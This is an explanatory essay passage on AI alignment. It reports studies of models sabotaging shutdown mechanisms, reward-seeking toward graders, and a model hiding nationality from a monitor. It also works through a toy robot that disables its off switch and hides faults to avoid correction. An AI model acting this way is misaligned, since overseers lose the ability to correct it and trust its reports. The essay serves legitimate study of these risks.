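Each of these agents was a network that chose its next move directly from the screen, without planning, and used its critic only in training. A planner with the same critic would instead steer towards whatever the critic rated highest, so it would probably run to the wall and stop. The experiments show how a critic can learn the wrong thing from a correct reward, but they don't measure how often this happens in planners.

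### Models that side with the grader

Drift can also lead an agent to pursue its score more closely at the expense of what its designers want. In reinforcement learning for language models, a program called a grader often scores the answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to pursue high scores from the grader for their own sake. This is hard to detect from ordinary behavior, because a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do the task properly act alike whenever the grader rewards good work.

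The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each model then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table gives the share of trials in which each model broke the promise.

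| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed about the grader shifted the early version's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests that used harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, with no grader involved, the models' sensitivity changed comparatively little during training.

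*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the trend. The trend may therefore depend on how a developer trains a model, or for how long.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for explaining such differences. Teun van der Weij and colleagues use it to measure the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common.

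Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the paper's toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it was very rare at the start. To see why this might happen, suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets at most 1,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets at most 10. Working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts either way, so variety gives it an advantage over specialized tricks.

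If the hypothesis is right, it makes things harder for developers, because varied training is also the standard fix for the CoinRun problem. Moving the coin around teaches an agent that the right-hand wall doesn't matter, but training on many games, each with a different goal, could teach it to look for whatever earns points.

A language model's goal can even shift during one long task, while its training and instructions stay the same. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues gave several models a goal and then exposed them to pressure towards a competing one. All drifted to some degree, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Newer models may drift more or less. Like o3, the tested models have no written cost function for scoring simulated plans, so their drift can't come from the kind of critic that LeCun describes.

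### Can further training correct the critic?

On an optimistic view, a critic's mistakes correct themselves. After the robot lays out cups in an empty lounge, the critic learns from the intrinsic cost of the dull evening that follows. If each such afternoon removes a fifth of the remaining error, the critic's overrating of cups falls from 6 points to less than 1 in nine afternoons.

The CoinRun experiments support this view. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the new levels learned to go for the coin, even though it received no reward information there.

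A little variety in training isn't always enough to stop an agent from relying on the wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze with the cheese always in the top right corner, then tried letting the cheese appear in larger and larger areas around it. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. Correcting the critic may also leave the policy unchanged, as the agent that walked through the wall suggests.

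An agent never corrects some errors because they keep it away from the evidence that would expose them. For example, someone who avoids a drug doesn't find out how it feels. Reward-seeking is hard to correct for a different reason. Højmark and colleagues agree that further training usually reduces ordinary mistakes about the goal, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will score highly already earns full reward, so training has nothing to penalize.

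Byrnes's main objection concerns plans that can't be undone. The intrinsic cost corrects the critic only after the agent has carried out a plan. That is soon enough when a bad plan only wastes time, but not when the agent has copied itself to a computer beyond its designers' reach or rewritten its reward function. If the critic wrongly approves such a plan even once, there may be no later chance to correct it.

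Byrnes also points out that more accurate predictions aren't always an improvement. If the robot could hack its own cost module, a perfectly accurate critic would rate that plan highly. A critic that rated it badly would be making an error, but the designers would want to keep that error. Byrnes therefore thinks designers should judge each change to the critic by whether it brings the agent closer to what they intended, even if the change makes the critic's cost predictions less accurate.

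## Why would such an agent resist correction?

Designers would worry less about irreversible plans if people could always stop the agent in time. But if the care-home robot has an off switch on its back, it may disable the switch, even though nobody has given it a wish to survive and its cost function still counts only smiles and energy.

The robot is planning a ten-hour day of jokes at −9 an hour, and it predicts an even chance that a nurse will switch it off after three hours. While it is off it sees no smiles and uses no energy, so those hours cost 0. Its expected total is

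½ × (−90) + ½ × (−27) = −58.5.

Disabling the switch takes 5 units of energy, which carries a penalty of 10 points, and leaves the robot free to tell jokes all day. The total is −90 + 10 = −80, so the robot disables the switch. It would do the same whenever it put the chance of a shutdown above about 16%.

The nurse might instead turn the robot off only for a moment, to install the rule that makes it serve tea. The robot then has its usual reason to protect a faulty rule. Suppose it has an even chance of spending seven hours under the new rule. If it is telling jokes, it expects to lose 3.5 points, less than the 10 it would give up by resisting, so it accepts the correction. If it has found the sedative, it expects to lose 98 points, so it resists, even though the correction is more urgent.

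A seemingly harmless detail of the cost function can reverse all this. If the designers add 10 points to every hour the robot is running, an hour of jokes costs 1, tea 2 and idling 6, so its choice of activity stays the same. But an hour switched off still costs 0, which is now the lowest cost available. The robot would therefore press its own switch. If it couldn't reach the switch, it would have a reason to behave badly enough that a nurse would turn it off.

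### What must be true for this to happen

An agent that plans by simulating the future will plan to avoid being switched off only if its world model can represent that event. AlphaZero simulates only positions on a board, and no move it can consider affects its power supply. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), a project at Utrecht University, made this objection to the idea of chess programs that protect themselves, arguing that such an algorithm's goal means nothing outside the search space its designers defined. The objection seems right about chess programs, but it is less reassuring about a robot whose world model learned from a year in a lounge full of nurses, because that model could include people switching the robot off. Even that robot might predict a shutdown badly, since it records nothing while it is off.

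For the robot to resist shutdown, its planning horizon must also be long enough. If it plans only five hours ahead, the possible shutdown lowers its expected score by 9 points. Disabling the switch would lower it by 10, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If it plans six hours ahead, the expected loss from shutdown is 13.5 points, so it disables the switch. This is why some researchers want to keep horizons short. A critic can have the same effect as a longer horizon if it has learned to assign low value to what follows a shutdown.

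Finally, the robot needs an action that affects the switch or its use, and its search has to find that action. For example, it might have an arm that can reach the switch on its back, or a speaker through which it could tell the nurse that the switch is broken.

### The general argument

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems would protect themselves from harm, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) illustrated self-protection with a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on.

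Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. Some things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so he inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue them.

LeCun and others replied that such fears come from projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the point mathematically by asking what people could predict about an agent's behavior if they knew its environment but not its goal.

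Suppose the robot can either let the nurse switch it off for good or stay on and settle permanently into tea, jokes or idling. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four end states, one to each, and being off gets the highest reward in only six. In the other 18, a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid being switched off.

The proof pairs each set of rewards that favors shutdown with one that favors staying on. If being off is the best end state, swapping its reward with tea's makes tea the best. The sets that favor shutdown can therefore never be in the majority. If the robot could settle into 999 activities instead of three, being off would be best in one case out of a thousand.

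Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in that state, V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can earn from there, and γ is the discount factor. The average runs over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present moment, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being permanently off has a power of ½. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent end states has a power of ⅔, because the better of two random rewards averages ⅔.

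The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the world has finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it acts optimally. "Most" goals means most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, each counted equally. The main result on shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes average reward over unlimited time and can never leave the off state. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to choose a good reward. They expected the main conclusions to hold more widely, but only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

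### Does the theorem say anything about real agents?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the theorem gives little reason to expect an AI to take power from humanity. His first objection is that it shows only that most goals would lead an agent to keep its options open. An agent could do that for a benign goal, such as saving the whales.

He then replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten such states and the robot has three other activities, the best end state lies in Dreamland in ten cases out of 13. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to remove. If that seems absurd because the ten dreams hardly differ from one another, then counting states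 was already a poor way to predict what agents do.

Thorstad's last objection is that swapping rewards provides no information about the agent somebody actually built. He would much rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. The values he assigns to these two acts can be swapped on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up preferring robbery. Likewise, training gives an agent some goals far more readily than others.

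These are good objections to predicting behavior from a count of possible goals, but they don't apply to the off-switch calculation, which starts from a known goal. The care-home robot gives every state in Dreamland a cost of 0, the same as being off, and avoids them all.

Thorstad also separates what would help an agent from what it will do. Money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and finds that it would be somewhat biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. But he finds no better than even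 odds that it would choose to promote its own survival or acquire resources.

The robot's expected loss from a possible shutdown is 31.5 points, so, consistent with Gallow's argument, it wouldn't use 16 units of energy, worth 32 points, to prevent one. But it lacks the moral scruples Thorstad describes, because nothing in its cost function could produce them. Thorstad's bank example is more relevant to language models, which learn about many human values at once. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, and it said no on moral grounds. That is some evidence of moral understanding, though a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

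Philosophers dispute the claim about goals as well. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue one of its goals, because it no longer has that goal. Even if they are right, a planner that scores possible futures by its current rule will give a lower score to those in which dropping a goal leads to worse results by that rule.

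Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the original claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power until someone knows what it wants. For example, whether a master key gives the robot more power than a bigger battery depends on whether it needs to enter more rooms or work longer hours. The ranking is clearer near the extreme, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would be at least as well placed as any other, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which today's care-home robots don't have.

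### Hunger, pain and curiosity

LeCun's design specifies some of the agent's goals. Byrnes considers three of the proposed drives in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A robot with the hunger drive might predict that people won't always recharge it. It could try to persuade them, but getting control of a charger would be better for it because it would no longer need their permission. A robot with the pain drive has a similar reason to get away from people who might hurt it or fail to protect it. A curious robot might predict that its owners will run out of interesting things for it to do.

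A robot's drives affect whether it has a reason to avoid being switched off. If an hour switched off has a cost of 0, a robot that felt only hunger and pain would lose nothing by being off, since those drives mostly add to its cost. But curiosity and company lower the cost, and a robot would miss out on both while it was off.

Byrnes argues that deleting the three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to want control and resources. Byrnes also argues that treating robots well, another proposed solution, may not be enough. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues, but most of them also care about kindness and friendship for their own sake, and someone without those motives may cooperate only while it benefits them.

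The three drives do supply reasons to seek control, but LeCun also proposed drives for company and empathy. The agent's behavior depends on how all these drives are weighted, and nobody has chosen the weights yet. If a robot loses 20 points for frightening a resident and avoids losing 5 by having a private charger, it won't frighten anyone to get the charger. But for this to work, the empathy drive would have to measure fear correctly.

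### When fixing the agent stops working

When an agent does the wrong thing, engineers switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, train it again, and watch what it does. For the racing boat that went in circles, for example, they could add rewards for passing points along the course. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop and agrees that it works well today.

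He thinks it will eventually fail because it depends on the agent not planning around it. Just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that predicts its programmers will switch it off if they notice a fault can plan around that, for example by hiding the fault until it has copied itself elsewhere. Until then, developers would see steadily better demonstrations and larger profits, so they could not tell from commercial success that a failure was coming.

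Suppose the designers catch the robot disabling its switch and decide to penalize it 100 points each time they catch it again. Disabling the switch gains the robot 21.5 points, so it will still do so whenever it estimates the chance of getting caught at less than 21.5%. The designers would stop seeing the behavior and might well conclude that they had fixed it, but the penalty would only have given the robot a reason to avoid getting caught.

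The natural reply is that agents improve gradually, so long before one can deceive its programmers, a clumsier one will try and fail. If a robot tries to avoid correction by cutting a wire on its own back but cuts the wrong one, its designers will learn that it resists correction.

Byrnes grants that people will notice such behavior in time, but doubts that they will know how to fix it. For decades, researchers have watched planners exploit badly designed scores, and they have mostly responded by blocking each trick as it appeared. That works while the agent is confined and the programmers can still respond to what it does. But moving the switch out of the robot's reach, for instance, removes one action but not the robot's reason for taking it.

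An agent's visible attempt to resist correction would be a useful warning, because it would give developers grounds to stop and look for a better objective. One proposal is to make the agent unsure of its own goal, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence about what that goal should be. How much the warning helps depends on whether developers do stop, and on how long agents are capable enough to attempt resistance but not to hide it.

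### What language models do about shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a simple task. Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and the rate of sabotage varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions. Oddly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it came in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

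Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to find out why it resisted shutdown. The team's paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting.

Clear instructions haven't worked on every model. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade told models to put shutdown above any other instruction. This mostly reduced resistance, but OpenAI's o3 still resisted at times, and Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade's researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions couldn't fully explain the resistance.

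An agent that resists correction only to finish its task is still showing instrumental convergence, though people often present this explanation as a reassuring alternative. The care home robot disables its switch for the same reason, to get through its jokes. DeepMind's result is reassuring because a sentence in plain English removed the motive. The result also counts against the idea that Gemini was protecting itself for its own sake.

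The results of a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz are harder to explain this way. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a good history, although the prompts didn't stress finishing any task. In separate tests by Google DeepMind, self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared once the researchers removed language that stressed the goal, and such language is very rare in the prompts that businesses use. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers suggested, according to a second Fortune article (2026), that the models may be reproducing patterns in human writing, where people protect those they care about, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either would be a different problem from a planner's calculation about how to reach its goal, and might need a different remedy.

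### LeCun's answer

LeCun thinks engineers can prevent all of this. In October 2026, he called that year's incidents "totally preventable", including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems, "were leaky and horribly designed". He blamed a poor understanding of cybersecurity at many AI labs.

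At a meeting in Seoul eleven days later, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean article *Yann LeCun: AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction* (Park, 2026). He argued that present systems aren't clever enough to control people and that, with proper standards, building AI is safer than building jets. He also said that no superhuman AI will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually in many fields. *Steering the future of AI* (Digital Watch, 2025) reported that he relies on built-in guardrails for future systems.

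He has a strong point about the sandboxes. An agent can't attack a system it can't reach, so better security would have stopped this attack whatever the agents' goals were. His other remark is less comforting than it sounds, because a robot that disables its switch to tell more jokes is also doing what its cost function specifies. And if METR is right that these agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score them, it is hard to say they were doing exactly what anyone had asked for.

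## Do limits on the planner keep it safe?

For future systems, LeCun wants limits inside the planner as well as secure sandboxes around it. Other researchers have proposed planners that avoid uncertain plans, settle for a fairly good plan or look only a short way ahead. All of these methods assume an imperfect cost function and are meant to limit the harm an agent does by minimizing it. The care-home robot's sedative is a hard test for them because its cost is −36 an hour, against −9 for jokes, and the robot's world model correctly predicts the smiles.

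### Guardrails

LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, separates the planner's task from its guardrails. The task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. The guardrail costs, which nothing may alter, apply to every predicted state along the way. The planner looks for actions that minimize

T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ),

where T is the task cost and G is the sum of the guardrail costs.

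LeCun thinks this is safer than fine-tuning, the extra training that developers use to make a language model behave well. He told Manyika that developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but there will always be many less common ones they didn't cover. A planner checks each new plan against its guardrails, so they apply even to a request that nobody foresaw. In a 2025 talk transcribed by Digital Watch, LeCun said such a system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and he called the design safe by construction. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he also said acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

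He also gives a mathematical argument against language models in his slides. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. But the formula holds only if a model never recovers from a mistake, and models like R1-Zero have learned to check their work and try again.

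The case for guardrails is stronger. Engineers have long used planners that keep the temperature or pressure in a chemical plant within set limits. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online essay, points out that people who understood the world model's predictions could also check a plan for catastrophic states before the agent acted.

Unlike a chemical plant, which has a thermometer, the care home has no instrument that measures good care. Suppose the designers add a guardrail cost of 20 points for every hour a resident spends sedated. The plan's cost rises from −36 to −16, still lower than the cost of telling jokes. The robot would change its choice only if the guardrail added more than 27 points. In his slides, LeCun treats guardrails as costs to minimize, but in his talks he describes them as rules the system must obey. A strict rule against sedation would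 prevent this plan whatever its score.

Even a strict ban needs a detector that recognizes sedation in a predicted state. Suppose the detector catches 99% of sedation plans, and the search considers 1,000 versions that vary the dose, the time and the drink used to hide the drug. About ten get past the detector, and the robot picks the one it rates highest. If the detector's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 1,000 is about 0.004%.

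A guardrail can also check only what the world model predicts. If a resident's breathing rate is one of the unpredictable details that AMI Labs wants its world models to leave out, no guardrail can respond to it. And a guardrail can't catch a failure when the world model wrongly predicts a success, as the models in Imgrund and colleagues' tests often did.

LeCun says in the Digital Watch transcript that designing the guardrails is "not a solved problem". His slides compare designing them to making laws, which people already do for one another and for "superhuman entities". The comparison is less encouraging than he intends, because Hibbard rejected laws for machines on the grounds that laws have loopholes.

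### Avoiding uncertain plans

Among the problems still to solve, LeCun's slides list "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space". A common approach is to train several world models on the same data, starting each from different random settings. They tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about strange ones, so the planner can add a penalty for disagreement:

cost = average predicted cost + λ × disagreement,

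where λ sets how cautious the planner is.

Suppose the robot has five world models and no experience of the sedative. The models predict costs of −36, −20, −2, 4 and 4 for an hour under the drug. The average is −10, slightly better than telling jokes. The standard deviation is about 16, and with λ = 1, adding this raises the plan's cost to about 6, so the robot tells jokes.

But this protection disappears as the robot learns. Once all five models have learned the drug's effects, they all predict −36 and the penalty is zero. An uncertainty penalty protects people only from plans whose results the robot can't predict, and the robot can now predict what the sedative will do.

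Two systems from 2020 made penalties of this kind popular for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. In MOPO, each of several world models estimates its own margin of error, and the agent subtracts a multiple of the largest margin from its reward. Trained on recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run, MOPO learned to make it jump while running, and earned more reward for this than any recorded attempt. If MOReL's models disagree too much about an action, the system treats that action as leading to a dead end with a very low reward. MOReL matched or beat the best earlier results on standard benchmarks.

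Later methods refine the penalty. MOBILE (2023) measures how far the models disagree about the value of what comes next, so a disagreement that makes no difference to the reward counts for little. A 2024 paper, *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raised doubts about why such penalties work. It reports that existing methods failed completely when a perfect simulator replaced the learned world model, leaving no uncertainty to penalize. These methods simulate only a few steps and then rely on the critic, which may never have learned anything about the states where the simulation stops. The penalties had been partly hiding this fault.

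Several models can also share a mistake. Because the robot's records contain no falls, five world models trained on them could all predict that it will waltz without falling, and their agreement would make the plan look safe.

LeCun also wants an agent to estimate how reliable its predictions are, but for nearly the opposite purpose. He told Manyika that an agent uncertain about the outcome of an action should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He compares this to babies throwing toys from a highchair to see whether they fall. A robot that learns this way would treat disagreement about the sedative as a reason to try it.

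### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter take caution much further in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealized agent considers a huge collection of possible world models and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 99.9%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the selected models.

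One model in the collection might fit everything the robot has seen, but predict that opening the medicine cabinet for the first time will make everything go as badly as possible forever. Nothing the robot observes before then can count against this model, because it makes the same predictions as the others until the cabinet opens. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include it, the robot leaves the cabinet shut, even if every other model predicts 40 smiles.

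Cohen and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about the collection of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to think of the event in advance. This is an advantage over guardrails, which cover only what somebody wrote down.

The same reasoning would stop the robot from trying a new kind of biscuit. The agent can therefore hand control to a mentor, either a person or a program that people already trust. Once the mentor has done something, it is no longer unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often.

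A misleading precedent can undermine this safeguard. If a nurse acting as mentor once sedates a resident in severe distress, giving a sedative is no longer a new event, so the theorem no longer rules out the robot using one to make people smile. The agent is also a theoretical ideal, since weighing so many world models would take far more computing power than a real robot has.

### Picking from the better plans

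Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, starts with plans that people already consider ordinary. A human carer would choose plan x with probability P(x). The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps them from the best down until their probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of the kept plans at random, with probability proportional to P(x).

The kept plans have a total probability of q under P, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the new total 1. (The exact formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also divides the probability fairly among plans that tie at the cutoff.) Its probability of choosing any plan, Q(x), is therefore at most P(x)/q. If harm is never negative, then

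expected harm = Σ Q(x) × harm(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x) × harm(x).

The last sum is the expected harm of ordinary care. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of an ordinary carer. This bound holds however wrong the score is, because the score doesn't appear in it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is almost certainly safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible for the wrong quality might be left with only the rotten one.

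A smaller q gives a better score and a weaker guarantee. If the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve, the trade looks like this:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score above ordinary plans | Most harm, compared with ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 standard deviations | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.7 standard deviations | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.4 standard deviations | 1,000 times |

Suppose a carer would give an unneeded sedative in one hour out of 100,000, and that this plan scores better than any other. The quantilizer always keeps the plan, and at q = 0.01 the robot chooses it in one hour out of 1,000. A robot that always picks the best-scoring plan would choose it every hour, so the quantilizer is much safer. But over a year of ten-hour days, the quantilizing robot makes 3,650 choices and has a 97% chance of sedating the residents unnecessarily at least once. If it had just copied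 the carer, the chance would have been about 4%.

Choosing hour by hour also weakens the guarantee for plans that take several hours. If a harmful plan needs an unusual choice in each of three hours, the quantilizer could make it one million (100³) times as likely. The robot could instead pick a whole day's plan at once, which keeps the factor at 100 for the day. But then the designers need to know how likely a carer is to choose each possible plan for the day.

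*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted set of plans would come from. Records of good carers are an obvious source, but they include the carers' mistakes, and a network trained to imitate the records will add its own. Someone also has to decide how selective the agent should be. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a similar agent whose reward signal may be false. The designer sets that agent's threshold by hand, and the paper leaves open when the agent could adjust it from experience.

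### Staying close to trusted behavior

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any plan can become. Another method lets the agent optimize freely but penalizes it for moving away from a trusted policy. Developers of language models already do this with the KL penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a stricter version.

People often choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under normal conditions. In a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars mix with human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short travel times, because faster traffic means shorter trips when everybody drives normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the ramps onto the highway. Traffic on the highway flowed freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

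Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy by its correlation, r, with the true reward under a base policy, such as normal driving. They call the proxy hackable if optimizing it yields less true reward than the base policy earns. A proxy can avoid being hackable much more easily under this definition than under Skalse and colleagues', which calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order.

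Their main theorem puts a floor under the true result:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in how often they are in a given state and take a given action there. If the agent does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite.

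Suppose the correlation between smiles and good company is 0.8 under ordinary care, the base policy gives the sedative in one hour out of 100,000, and always giving it would raise the proxy by 7 standard deviations. χ² would then be about 100,000, making the penalty √(0.36 × 100,000), or about 190. The penalty is much larger than the gain, so a robot that maximizes the expression in square brackets avoids the sedative. The KL divergence for the same change is only about 11.5, because it grows with the logarithm of how unusual an action is.

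It also matters whether the penalty covers the states an agent reaches or only its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step because the proxy counted the cost of insulin. Each action looked almost normal, but together they led to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several simulated tasks. These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

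| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes care (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty was worse than not optimizing at all in every task, while optimizing it with the χ² penalty was always better. However, the table shows each method at its best strength, which the researchers found by checking the true reward. Designers who need a proxy can't check the true reward, so they can't choose the strength this way. They also can't calculate r exactly, although the theorem uses it to set the strength of the penalty.

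### Planning one step at a time

Many harmful plans need preparation. Suppose the medicine cabinet is locked, the key hangs in the office, and the robot picks the plan with the lowest total score. It could spend an hour tidying the office, which scores −2, take the key, and use the sedative in the next hour. The two hours total −38, while two hours of jokes total −18. A robot that looked only one hour ahead would compare −2 for tidying with −9 for jokes, and tell jokes.

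Such a robot would also never lay the tables for tomorrow's party. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, deal with this by letting people supply the foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. Their method trains it to maximize

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent lays the tables because a nurse thinks it is a good idea. MONA changes how an agent learns, but a planner could do something similar by simulating one step and using a person's forecast instead of the critic.

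Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to influence any later state or reward, but the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

In the first MONA experiment, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for valid tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, sometimes all with the same answer, so that a bad program could pass. Training with MONA on the same rewards produced a model that scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

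The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to accept it. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

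In the third, an agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. Agents with long horizons blocked the camera with a box and then earned reward for pushing both boxes into the hole. MONA's agent pushed in only one. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with large errors, some horizons let the agent do the task without being long enough for it to learn to block the camera.

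Approval must come from a forecast of the outcome. When the researchers based approval on the actual outcome after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the model learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned.

MONA does nothing about a harmful plan that takes only one step. If a nurse leaves the cabinet open, the robot can give the sedative within the hour, and only disapproval worth more than 27 points would stop it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than people can judge accurately. They also warn that a model might pursue longer schemes for reasons that don't come from MONA training, such as a character it picked up elsewhere.

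### What the limits cost

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind doubts that making an agent optimize less strongly would add enough safety to justify the loss in performance. The idea is that an agent has to search harder to find a way to cheat than to find the behavior people want. But a weaker search makes all of the agent's plans worse, including the good ones. DeepMind is more favorable to short horizons, which needn't harm performance on short tasks.

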